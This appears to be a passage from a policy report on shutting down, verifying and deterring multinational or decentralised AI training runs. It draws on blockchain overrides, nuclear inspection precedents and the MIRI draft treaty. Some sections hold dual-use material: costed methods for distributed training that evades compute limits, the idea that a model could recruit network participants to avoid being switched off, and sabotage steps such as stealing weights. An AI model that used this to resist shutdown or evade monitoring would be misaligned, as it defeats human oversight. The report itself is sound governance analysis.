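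A halt with no prospect of ending also makes breaking out more attractive. *International Security Applications* models the choice between two rival blocs. Staying in the agreement is worth 1, winning the race is worth U, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Breaking out is the better choice when U × (1 − p) × w is greater than 1, where p is the probability of catastrophe in an open race and w is the chance that the first side to break out wins. With U at 1.5 and p at 10 percent, a state would need about a 74 percent chance of winning. If a permanent halt reduced the value of staying in to 0.8, a 59 percent chance would be enough. The inputs are guesses, and the result depends heavily on how much a state values winning. Even so, raising the quorum for resuming from six to eight could make an illicit restart more likely if some members concluded that they would never get a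 lawful one.

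## Networks built without an off switch, and the times they were overridden

The members of a joint project can at least list the governments that would have to agree to a halt, but nobody can make such a list for a network that anyone may join. Several startups want to train AI models on such networks, using computers contributed by many separate owners. The model would survive as long as enough of those owners stayed connected. Blockchains work similarly, and people have stopped or reversed several of them in emergencies, though their designers often meant this to be impossible.

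### Long's No-Off Problem

*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, by Alexander Long of the decentralised-training startup Pluralis Research, describes the danger of a model that can't be switched off. A few people can stop a model run by one company by cutting the power to its servers or isolating its data centres, but a model spread over a network keeps running as long as the remaining computers can together hold all of it.

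Suppose a network has 1,000 participants and any 100 of them could hold the model. To stop it, 901 have to leave, and they have to leave faster than newcomers replace them. If 50 leave each day and nobody joins, the network fails in less than three weeks. If 40 join each day, it lasts about three months, and if 50 join, it never fails. Long adds that a model able to influence people could recruit participants itself, even if it weren't self-aware.

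Profit keeps participants in the network. Long expects them to own a share of the model, so the more valuable it becomes, the more they give up by leaving. For the network to stop, outsiders would also have to turn down the chance to join. Some payment schemes would make leaving even harder to coordinate. If a network paid out a fixed $100,000 a day, each of 1,000 equal participants would get $100. If 800 left on principle, the remaining 200 would get $500 each.

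Departures would still slow the training, so the No-Off Problem is worst for a model that is finished or nearly finished.

Outsiders might try to disrupt a dangerous run by joining it in bad faith. Long thinks this could work only if the network's checks on contributed work were imperfect. If the checks were very good, the only option might be physical interference, for example with communications.

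Long still argues that decentralised training would lower the overall risk from AI. Companies neglect safety partly because they fear their rivals, and he expects this pressure to ease if pooled computers can train larger models than any single company. Smaller countries could own part of a model and help shape it, instead of depending on foreign suppliers. Outsiders could see the training data and methods, which would make it harder to hide deliberate flaws. And if no participant could extract the full weights, nobody acting alone could remove the model's safeguards.

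Long's argument about competition works only if networks outgrow the largest companies. In that case the No-Off Problem would also be at its worst, because nobody could switch off the most capable model. Long also overstates what openness achieves, since developers who know exactly what went into a model can still be surprised by its behaviour. He doesn't estimate how the benefits compare with the danger, and his employer has a commercial interest in the answer. But he does call the No-Off Problem the most significant long-term risk of the approach.

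Kryś and colleagues agree that the problem is real and explain why it would be worse than publishing a model's weights. Anyone can download a published model, but running a large one at scale takes specialised chips, which are mostly in data centers that governments can find. A network that trained and ran models on its members' own machines might leave governments with no obvious place to intervene and nobody to hold accountable. Kryś and colleagues expect agents to make this even harder, and they know of no clear solution.

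They take no position on whether decentralised AI is good or bad overall. Like Long, they think it could spread power more widely. They also suggest that governments may not need to intervene if these models stay far behind the frontier and society develops good enough defences.

### How large decentralised training has become

Decentralised training runs are still much smaller than frontier runs. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated that the largest had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the computation used to train xAI's Grok 4. The fastest active network it found had about 1/300 of the computing speed of a frontier data centre.

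The computation used in decentralised training runs had been growing about 20-fold a year since 2020, while that used in frontier runs had recently been growing fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI considers a frontier-scale run over the internet technically feasible, but doubts that anyone will gather enough chips for one this decade.

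Earlier networks give some idea of how much computing power people might contribute. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their machines to simulate proteins, could have supplied about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at its peak speed, similar to the amount used to train GPT-4. The Bitcoin network's equipment is worth about $30 billion, which would pay for one gigawatt-scale AI data center. A data center of that size was enough for a frontier training run in 2025.

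Long's comparison with Bitcoin is more optimistic. He estimates that Bitcoin used an average of 17 gigawatts in 2022, about 70 times the power needed by the 350,000 AI chips that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024. But Bitcoin's specialised chips can't train models, and AI chips cost much more per watt, so comparing the value of the equipment seems more useful.

Training over many sites also wastes some computation. Going from one site to eight reduces performance as much as cutting the computation by a factor of 1.5. A simple extrapolation by Epoch AI suggests that a run with 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as a centralised one.

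In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe their own training run, the best documented of 2026. They trained a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens (words and word fragments). At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, this took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* implies about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, so the gap was still about a thousandfold.

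Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 percent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought people would have enjoyed using such a model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026. Clark's *ImportAI 449* (2026) reports about 20 participants, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reports more than 70, perhaps because participants could come and go during the run.

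A larger model doesn't necessarily mean a larger training run. According to Cruz's *Orion-100B*, the startup Macrocosmos began training a model with 100 billion weights over the internet. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos' Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* reports that the run used 48 Nvidia A100 chips in five American data centers. At the 30 percent efficiency Cruz reports, those chips would need about 3,500 years to do as much computation as training Grok 4 took.

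### The switches these networks still have

In Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), the investor Jake Brukhman argues that a worldwide network of millions of devices cannot be "outspent, sanctioned, or seized" the way a data center can. His firm has invested in the field. Existing networks are much easier to stop than the one he imagines.

Anyone with suitable hardware could offer to help train Covenant-72B, but a validator scored the contributions and chose which to include in each round. Participants exchanged their updates through storage accounts at one American company, Cloudflare. Whoever ran the validator could have stopped the joint run, and Cloudflare could at least have interrupted it. Neither could have recalled the model, because Lidin and colleagues published its intermediate and final checkpoints for anyone to use.

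The run was organised through Bittensor, a blockchain that rewards contributors with its own currency, TAO. The Opentensor Foundation, which supports Bittensor, had already shown that it could halt the blockchain. On July 2, 2024, a thief began emptying users' accounts at 19:06 UTC. The foundation noticed unusual transfers at 19:26 and cut the validators off from the rest of the network at 19:41, according to The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024). Transactions were still stopped about 35 hours later.

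In April 2026 Covenant AI, the company behind the model, left Bittensor and called its governance "decentralization theatre". Three people held the keys needed to approve network upgrades, and Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, claimed that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves effectively controlled them (The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026)). Dare also accused Steeves of suspending payments to Covenant's part of the network, which Steeves denied he could do (The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*). Dare's claims come from one side of a dispute, but the 2024 halt is good evidence that a small group could stop the network.

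The aftermath gives Long's argument some support. According to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, participants used published code to begin reviving the three parts of the network that Covenant had run. BlockEden.xyz describes plans to train a trillion-weight model on one of them. A network that is easy to halt for a few days may therefore still be hard to shut down permanently if the people who want it can rebuild it without its founders.

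### Bitcoin's emergencies of 2010 and 2013

Bitcoin has no head office and no official off switch. Computers called miners compete to add blocks of transactions to a shared record, the blockchain. If two versions of the record exist, the software follows the valid one with the most computation behind it. To undo a transaction, people therefore have to build an alternative version and put most of the miners' computing power behind it.

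On August 15, 2010, someone exploited a programming error to create 184 billion bitcoins, although the rules allow only 21 million. Jeff Garzik, a developer, reported the strange block at 18:08 UTC. Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, added a fix to the software at 21:35, according to Learn Bitcoin, and then asked everyone to upgrade. The corrected chain overtook the faulty one about 15 hours after the incident, according to Bitcoin Institute's *Value overflow incident* (2010).

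Nakamoto did not need everyone to cooperate. According to Bitcoin Wiki's *Value overflow incident*, many computers that hadn't upgraded kept building on the bad chain, but they switched automatically once the corrected chain was ahead. By then, the corrected chain had replaced 53 blocks.

The 2013 emergency was harder because the obvious remedy, upgrading everyone to the new software, would have taken days. On March 11, miners using version 0.8 of the Bitcoin software accepted a large block that many computers with older versions rejected, so the record split in two. The new version had about 60 percent of the computing power, according to *March 2013 Chain Fork Post-Mortem* (Andresen, 2013). Because version 0.8 accepted both chains, the split would end if most miners went back to the old version.

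Princeton CITP's *Analyzing the 2013 Bitcoin fork* reconstructs the response from the developers' chat log. The developers recognised the split at about 23:06 and at 23:45 agreed to return to the old version, 0.7. By then the operator of BTC Guild, a pool that combined the computing power of many miners, had written, "I can single handedly put 0.7 back to the majority hash power". BTC Guild controlled between 20 and 30 percent of the network's computing power. Even at 20 percent, its switch would have raised the old chain's share from 40 to 60 percent. A second pool, Slush, also switched, according to Cryptonewz (2013).

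The old chain caught up within hours, and the miners on the new one lost their earnings from 24 blocks. Arvind Narayanan, who wrote the Princeton analysis, doubts that thousands of small miners could have done the same. Each would have waited for the others, because a miner that switched too early might have wasted its work. Within a few more hours, so many people might also have upgraded that no single pool could reverse the split.

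The rescue depended partly on luck. BTC Guild's operator happened to be online, while another pool's operator wrote that nobody could look at it for an hour because the children had to go to school.

### Reversals and freezes on other blockchains

In June 2016 a thief exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain, and took about $50 million. The program's rules prevented the thief from withdrawing the money for several weeks. Ethereum's developers used this time to write new software that moved the money to an account from which investors could reclaim it. Most miners, exchanges and users adopted the change on July 20, 33 days after the theft. A minority refused and kept the original chain, now called Ethereum Classic.

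The BNB Chain halt of October 2022 was much quicker. A thief exploited a flaw in the link between two of its networks to steal assets valued at $570 million. The network had only a few dozen validators, and they agreed within hours to stop producing blocks. Elem and Talmon note that this limited further losses but suspended everyone else's transactions. The validators then blocked the thief with a list of forbidden addresses written into the software.

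When money was stolen from Cetus in May 2025, as described earlier, validators on Sui froze most of it within hours. A Sui transaction needs approval from validators with more than two-thirds of the staked currency, so those with about a third can block it by refusing. A vote that ended about a week after the theft approved the return of the frozen money.

Gnosis Chain took longer to do something similar. After the theft from Balancer in November 2025, the board that oversees its link to other blockchains temporarily stopped withdrawals of major currencies. In December the network's members approved new software to recover $9.4 million still frozen on the chain. Elem and Talmon estimate that this took about 30 days.

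| Override | Who acted | Whose agreement was enough | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin, 2010 | Nakamoto and other developers | Miners with most of the computing power | About 3.5 hours from report to fix; about 15 hours for the corrected chain to win |
| Bitcoin, 2013 | A few developers and two mining pools | Miners with most of the computing power; one pool could tip the balance | About 40 minutes to decide; hours to take effect |
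| Ethereum, 2016 | Developers, miners and exchanges | No fixed number; most of the network adopted it | 33 days |
| BNB Chain, 2022 | Validators | Enough of a few dozen validators to stop new blocks | Hours |
| Bittensor, 2024 | The Opentensor Foundation | The foundation alone | 35 minutes from the start of the theft |
| Sui, 2025 | Validators, then a vote | About a third of the stake to freeze; a much larger share to recover | Hours to freeze; about a week to recover |

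Stopping was usually much faster than repairing the damage, and Elem and Talmon find the same pattern in their wider sample. Small groups of key holders typically took about 30 minutes to contain a theft, appointed councils took 60 to 90 minutes, and collective votes took days or weeks.

The power to intervene is also more common than the word "decentralised" suggests. Elem and Talmon cite a survey of 166 blockchains in which 16 could already freeze funds and another 19 could gain that ability with fairly small changes.

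### Sanctions on a program that nobody controlled

Tornado Cash was a service on Ethereum that mixed many people's deposits so that outsiders couldn't easily trace the money. Its developers had given up the ability to change its core programs. In August 2022 the US Treasury banned Americans from using it, saying that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had laundered money through it.

Companies complied quickly. Circle, which issues a digital currency tied to the dollar, blocked the listed addresses, freezing about $75,000, a very small fraction of what Tornado Cash had handled. Many people stopped using the service, but its programs kept running on Ethereum.

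Many of Ethereum's validators tried to exclude the service's transactions, and for a time most new blocks left them out. But one willing validator can include a transaction if the others accept its block, so these refusals delayed transactions without stopping them. On Sui, validators with about a third of the stake can stop a transaction completely by refusing it.

An American appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, because programs that nobody could change were not property the Treasury could sanction. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. They had reduced use of the service, but the Treasury never found anyone who could turn the programs off.

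In March 2023, a thief stole $197 million from the lending service Euler. The thief met even less technical resistance, because nobody could pause the service immediately. Euler got the money back by negotiating with the thief. Elem and Talmon regard this as a recovery through outside pressure rather than a successful override.

### Would a multinational run be as easy to override?

A multinational run would have fewer decision-makers than most of these networks. Nine governments can join one call, and under most of the rules discussed earlier, a few of them could stop the run. Their data centers are also known and cannot disappear the way an anonymous miner's computer can. In these respects, a joint project is much closer to BNB Chain than to the network Long fears.

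Members of a joint training run are less likely than participants in a cryptocurrency network to share an interest in stopping. A bug or a large theft threatens the value of everyone's currency, so most participants in the network gain from a quick repair. But when a training run stops, its members lose money and perhaps their lead over a rival, and some may not believe in the danger.

Bitcoin's developers had trouble with disputes of that kind too. They settled the 2013 split in less than an hour but deadlocked in 2015 over how large blocks should be. Princeton CITP explains that the split had a technically correct solution, whereas the parties to the later dispute had different goals. A disagreement over an ambiguous safety test would probably be more like the dispute over block size.

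Miners also have a reason to follow the majority, because few people will accept coins earned on an abandoned chain. Governments lack this reason, since one with a complete copy of a model can use it without its former partners' approval. A determined minority kept Ethereum Classic running even so, and a minority of governments could carry on with a model much more easily, unless the weights were kept divided or encrypted.

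Emergencies on a blockchain are unusually easy to see. Anyone with a copy of Bitcoin's record could find the 184 billion extra coins. A training run has no public record of what the model can do, and a spy who copies its weights leaves the originals in place, so the theft can go unnoticed. Even OpenAI was slow to identify its own agents as the likely source of the Hugging Face attack. Partners would need access to monitoring data to respond as quickly as Bitcoin's developers did.

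A late override can also be less useful for a training run than for a currency. Validators can return stolen currency by changing the record, sometimes weeks after the theft, but a vote cannot erase a copy of a model that a government has already taken.

The well-known overrides may make intervention look more reliable than it is. Elem and Talmon identified 601 thefts in which emergency measures were technically possible, and people used them in only 130. But those 130 accounted for about $7.5 billion of the $9.6 billion stolen, so people were much more likely to act when the losses were large. Governments might likewise unite against an obvious catastrophe, but they seem much less likely to do so while the danger is still open to interpretation, which may be the only time a halt would help.

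## Pause agreements: whether shared sites help or hinder verification

A pause agreement is a treaty in which states stop or cap the training of more capable AI systems by all their developers. Each government will comply only while it believes the others are complying, so inspectors have to establish where the advanced chips are, what they are running, and that nobody is training a model at a hidden site. Sharing data centers between several countries makes it easier to learn what known chips are running, but does little to reveal hidden ones.

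### Finding the chips and learning what they run

New chips are the easiest to track. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, only three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands supplies the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Inspectors at a few factories could count the chips as they leave.

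*The Closing Window* (2026) judges this considerably easier than tracing chips that companies have already sold. Smuggling makes sold chips hard to trace. On October 1, 2026, authorities arrested the owner of a California server business, who is accused of sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork. *5G CATS* (2026) notes that investigators in American smuggling cases reconstructed the route from shipping and payment records months or years later. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, review ways to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. They think governments could introduce these methods within about a year, and that they could also help monitor an international agreement.

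Learning what a known cluster is running is a separate problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites software that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Suppose this means that the software misses 5 percent of clusters that are training illegally and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. If inspectors applied it to 1,000 clusters, five of which were training illegally, it would flag four or five of those and about 50 others. The 95 percent figure also comes from data centers whose operators cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested such software against an operator who is trying to fool it, and its accuracy drops when a developer spreads a run over several providers.

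These checks cover only the chips that inspectors already monitor. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that a state could do forbidden research at a secret site, because running an existing model takes relatively few chips, and then use the results in training at a larger site.

### The limits in the MIRI draft

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). MIRI's researchers think that building superintelligence with current methods would probably end in human extinction. The draft proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Those two countries would be the first members of its executive council, and each could verify compliance independently.

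Under the draft, training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The limit for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, would be lower, at 10^23 FLOP (Rahman, 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*).

These limits are well below today's frontier. The treaty would have banned DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Covenant-72B, the decentralised run described above, would have needed approval. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how large a run must be to produce a dangerous model, and because algorithms improve every year, so the same computation produces a more capable model. Because of this algorithmic progress, they would also restrict research that advances towards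 superintelligence.

The draft treats chips similarly. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. A cluster of that size, working at 40 percent of its top speed, would take 18 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and five years to perform 10^24. An unmonitored cluster could therefore pass the lower limit fairly quickly, but would take impractically long to reach the upper one alone.

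The coalition would gather existing chips into monitored facilities because inspectors can cover only a limited number of sites. The United States had 1,079,000 H100 equivalents in October 2025, which could fit in 11 sites of about 100,000 chips each but would occupy more than 67,000 sites if split into clusters of 16. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access at first, because chips with reliable built-in verification of their use don't exist yet.

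This is an argument for large sites, which can be in different countries as long as inspectors can enter all of them. Split custody conflicts with consolidation only if a project divides its chips among a great many small sites.

Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up the American lead in AI, forgo some useful systems and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They think it would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now, but see no political will for adopting it.

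### Hosts that watch each other

Suppose nine countries have built a joint project and then sign a treaty with the MIRI limits. If the operator secretly started a large run, every host could see its own site drawing full power and exchanging data with eight foreign sites. A host that knew its share of the work could also estimate the run's total compute. If its site had performed 2 × 10^23 FLOP and all nine sites had done equal shares, the total would be about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, well over the limit.

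A single government can keep a run in its own country secret, but a run with sites in nine countries stays secret only if none of the nine governments reports it. Suppose each government has a 30 percent chance of reporting a forbidden run. If they all decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 96 percent. If six of them follow the same ally, only four decisions are independent, and the chance falls to 76 percent.

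Protection against theft makes this kind of monitoring harder. If a project encrypted the weights and sealed the chips so that no host could read the model, each host would also see less of what its own chips were doing. A host could still measure power and roughly estimate the amount of computation, which might be enough to enforce a FLOP limit. It would have more trouble telling a forbidden training run from heavy use of a finished model, and could hardly detect forbidden research at all.

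Foreign staff could fill part of this gap. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments needn't wait for years of hardware research. Its proposal for "Whole-Lab Inspection" would give American and Chinese inspectors broad physical access to frontier AI companies and read-only access to staff messages and work records. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent for such access between hostile powers in 1987, when they agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites (*Who Can Say No?*, 2026).

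Inspectors could do the same work if all the data centers were in one country, so this benefit does not depend on splitting the sites. A joint project does help in another way, because foreign engineers already work on it and know the system well enough to notice something odd. However, they may also want the project to continue.

Argentina and Brazil are the best-known case of neighbours inspecting each other's nuclear plants. Each had secretly worked on enriching uranium, which Argentina revealed in 1983 and Brazil in 1987. Their presidents then visited each other's facilities, and in 1991 the two governments founded a joint inspection agency known as ABACC. Each country's inspectors check the other's plants. They come largely from the two countries' nuclear institutions, so they know what the equipment should look like. The arrangement has lasted more than thirty years, and neither country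 has built a bomb.

ABACC is better evidence for mutual inspection than for shared sites, because each country owns and operates its own plants. Its task was also easier than verifying an AI pause would be, because only two countries were involved and both governments had largely lost interest in a bomb before they created the agency. Since 1994 the IAEA has inspected the same plants, which gives other countries a reason to trust the results. Even so, in 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see all of its centrifuges at Resende, saying it had to protect its technology. The two sides negotiated for months before agreeing on how to inspect the plant.

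Mutual monitoring can reassure only the governments that take part in it. If nine American allies shared a project, they might be able to detect any violation of a pause by one another, but China would have little reason to believe their reports. The nine might also decide together to break the pause. A pause between America and China would therefore need Chinese inspectors at all nine sites, whichever countries owned them. Shared sites would help most if America and China both belonged to the project, but such a project would also be the hardest to set up.

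### What spreads along with the sites

Each additional host country means another negotiation over visas, secrecy and the inspectors' right to enter at short notice, even if the number of chips stays the same.

Even moderate extra monitoring costs could matter. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models how long two AI powers would keep to a voluntary pause. In the model, halving the cost of monitoring makes cooperation sustainable for nearly 32 months, while doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. The paper's example, a plan by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes a five-year pause from 2035 to 2040. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but an arrangement that made inspections much more expensive could shorten a pause.

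A host can also shield its site from inspectors. Suppose each of nine hosts has a 3 percent chance of doing this in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 24 percent, compared with 3 percent for a single host. But a single host would hide all of the chips, while one of nine would usually hide only a ninth. A forbidden training run that would take 60 days on all of the chips would take 540 days on a ninth of them. The other members would have much more time to respond, so on this point splitting the chips among hosts seems to help more than it hurts, unless several hosts act together.

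The spread of skills is a more lasting problem. Each host of a joint project would acquire tens of thousands of chips and people who know how to run them. If the pause collapsed, nine countries might be ready to race instead of two. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American–Chinese pause without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before the next country or company caught up. A joint project that had trained engineers from seven other countries would probably shorten that period.

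Urenco, a shared uranium enrichment company, is a warning that joint projects can leak technology. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to develop centrifuges together under the supervision of a committee of the three governments. Urenco has produced nuclear fuel for decades, and none of its founders has used it to take over the others' plants. But in the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for a Dutch subcontractor, helped translate German centrifuge documents. He took the designs home in 1975 and used them in Pakistan's bomb programme, and his network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

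This one theft does not prove that sharing always leads to leaks, since a purely German project could also have had a spy. But sharing the work did put German secrets in a Dutch office, and the theft shows that partners can keep each other from seizing a plant and still lose its technology to an outsider. When Urenco later built a plant in New Mexico, it supplied the centrifuges as closed units so the American operators could use them without learning how to make them. Sealed chips would protect model weights in a similar way, but engineers who have learned to coordinate a large training run take that knowledge with them when they change jobs.

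Members that have invested heavily also have a reason to overlook violations. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Governments that had paid for a joint project would feel similar pressure to protect their investment. If a pause left their chips idle, every host would lose money, so the hosts responsible for reporting violations would share an interest in loosening the rules. The MIRI draft reduces this conflict of interest by allowing the sites to continue running existing models.

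### Distributed training below the reporting limit

The MIRI limit on unmonitored clusters works only if a developer can't do much with the small clusters that remain legal. Rahman, who also works at MIRI, tests this with a computer model of distributed training. The model combines results from published experiments to estimate how much efficiency a run loses when its chips are far apart and exchange data slowly.

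Rahman assumes that a well-funded developer trains for up to about two years over internet connections of ordinary household speed, with no cluster above the 16-chip limit, while the authorities actively look for violations. Training for longer would be pointless because a shorter run that started later, with better chips, better algorithms and more money, would overtake it. The longest sensible run lasts about 1/(g_H + g_S + g_I) years, where g_H, g_S and g_I are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. At recent rates this gives four and a half months. Rahman assumes that under a strict treaty hardware efficiency would grow by 6 percent a year, software efficiency by 50 percent and spending by 3 percent, which gives 740 days. A pause therefore makes slow, secret runs more attractive than they are now.

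The study concludes that such runs are feasible. Exceeding the MIRI limit of 10^24 FLOP would take about $1.6 million of hardware. Reaching 10^25, the level at which the European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties, would take about $31 million, and California's threshold of 10^26 would take $3.8 billion. At 10^25 FLOP, distributed training costs about three times as much as training in one place.

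Several assumptions favour the evader, including that the developer has as much good training data as it needs, keeps going for two years despite the growing risk of discovery, and loses no time to late or failed machines. Others are pessimistic about how well the technique works, and the Covenant-72B run did better in some respects than the model had predicted. The largest uncertainty is scale, because Rahman fitted the main efficiency estimates to experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated by factors of up to 300 in model size and 250 in the number of copies.

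The result for the lowest limit is convincing, since training Covenant-72B over the internet had already used about half of 10^24 FLOP. Rahman's claim that hidden runs could produce models as capable as the current frontier seems much less well supported. By the study's own measure of quality, the $3.8 billion run would yield a model about as good as one from an efficient run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP in a single data center. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, took more than three times that much compute. Rahman thinks this measure penalizes moderately inefficient runs too heavily, but the largest runs are much less efficient than that.

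The study also rates possible countermeasures:

| Countermeasure | Against private evaders | Against states | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Yes |
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | High | Low | Yes |
| Limit on a cluster's memory as well as its speed | Medium | Medium | Yes |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Yes |
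| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | No |

A registry is useful because distributed training wastes computation, so an evader has to find more chips than a central data center would need. However, location checks and chip licences don't work on many older chips. Adding a memory limit to the MIRI draft would require any cluster with more memory than 16 H100 chips to register, even if it was no faster than those chips. Rahman estimates that the limit would force an evader to run about five times as many clusters to train a model of the same quality, and would raise the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run by about half.

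More clusters would also mean more employees who might report violations. Rahman suggests rewarding them as the American financial regulator does, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty. Inspectors could then visit suspected sites at short notice, as Americans and Russians visited each other's nuclear facilities under their last arms treaty. They would have to visit several sites at once, because a well-designed run can continue after losing one.

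None of these measures rates highly against states, which are the parties to a pause agreement. Whistleblowing is the weakest because an American reward scheme cannot easily reach an engineer inside a foreign government's project. A multinational project would partly solve this for its own sites, since foreign engineers could go home and report what they had seen. It would not help with a secret national program that employed only that country's citizens. Worse, such a program could recruit people who had learned distributed training on the joint run.

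The gap that Rahman describes exists because of chips outside the registry, and it would be just as large if every declared data center were in one country. The joint sites don't create it, because a few buildings with tens of thousands of chips each are far above the reporting limit and easy to find.

### Stopping the production of chips that can train

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from American, British and Canadian institutions proposed a "hardwired pause" of perhaps ten years. Factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which can run existing models efficiently but restrict the operations that training needs. Two of the researchers, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the plan in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, published in Nautilus. They assume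 that the United States and China both want a pause but will keep to it only if each can verify that the other does.

They add in Mint, with the economist Barry Eichengreen, that states would phase out the older chips once enough inference-only chips were available. Some of the new chips could have an approved model built permanently into their circuits. Companies already make such chips, but few customers want them because new models replace old ones so quickly. A pause would remove that problem. Scientists could still use training-capable chips for declared research at internationally governed "scientific preserves".

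The plan relies on the concentration of the chip industry, which also makes new chips easy to count. Each of ASML's most advanced machines takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes to ship, and the company depends on mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss. *How to Catch a GPU* also judges that a halt to production is feasible and that nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips. A production halt would also remove one of the main dangers described in *Agreements Have a Clock*. In an ordinary pause, states keep adding chips, so a cheater can catch up with the frozen frontier faster each year. New chips that can't train wouldn't add to this danger either.

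Fithian is more optimistic about detection than Rahman, mostly because he is worried about a larger violation. He estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, and he thinks it would be very hard to divert that many while pretending to use them for something else. Rahman asks how cheaply someone could break a legal limit far below the frontier. Both can be right. Under a pause with the MIRI limits, some small violations would probably go unnoticed, but a secret run large enough to beat the best existing model would be much easier to detect. How much the small violations matter depends on how fast algorithms improve.

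At first, the location of existing sites would matter more under a hardwired pause than it does now. Factories would no longer make training chips, so a host with a ninth of the existing ones would have a ninth of the world's remaining training capacity, and its rivals could not build more. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday concede that the pause might fail without a complete enough census of existing chips. Fithian expects tax and sales records to help find most of them, since businesses normally report expensive equipment to claim deductions. These records would be less useful for finding chips that a government had bought secretly.

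Location would become less important over time only if states retired old chips quickly. Suppose they retire 15 percent of the remaining chips each year. After ten years a fifth would be left, but if algorithms improved by 50 percent a year, as Rahman assumes under a treaty, that fifth could do about eleven times as much useful training as the whole stock could at the start. To keep the amount of useful training the chips could do from growing, states would have to retire a third of the remaining chips every year.

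If they managed that, a host that seized an ordinary data center would eventually gain very little beyond the use of existing models. Governments would then worry more about who controlled the scientific preserves and the chip factories. The preserves would be the only places where anyone could legally train a large model, so their members would again have to decide how many countries should host them and how many should be able to shut them down.

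## Deterrence by threat of strikes when the run is spread over several states

A government that has no seat in a joint project and no treaty with its members can still try to stop the run by threatening force. The threat is believable only if the government can disable enough sites, is willing to attack the states that host them, and expects the damage to last.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

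In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states will threaten to attack each other's AI projects even without a treaty. They think a state might attack because it fears that a rival will gain weapons that overpower everyone else's, or that the rival will lose control of its AI and endanger everyone. They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and design their own successors. A state that expects its rivals to sabotage such a project has less reason to start one. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

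The table below shows their example of an escalation ladder, with the milder actions at the top. The last column, added for this report, describes how spreading the run over several countries would probably change each step.

| Step | Examples | Effect of spreading the run |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, hacking their phones | Easier, because more people and governments know about the work |
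| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights, degrading training, making chips fail more often | Easier to get in, and a fault at one site can spread to the others |
| Overt cyberattack | Disabling data centers or power plants, deleting code | Harder, unless the sites share software or a coordinator |
| Physical attack | Striking a data center or its power plant | Depends on how many sites the run needs |
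| Broader hostilities | Striking many data centers, threatening other assets | Becomes necessary if many sites must fail |

Attacking many data centers is a greater escalation than attacking one and carries a greater risk of general war. If a training run has spare sites, an attacker has to start with the larger attack to stop it.

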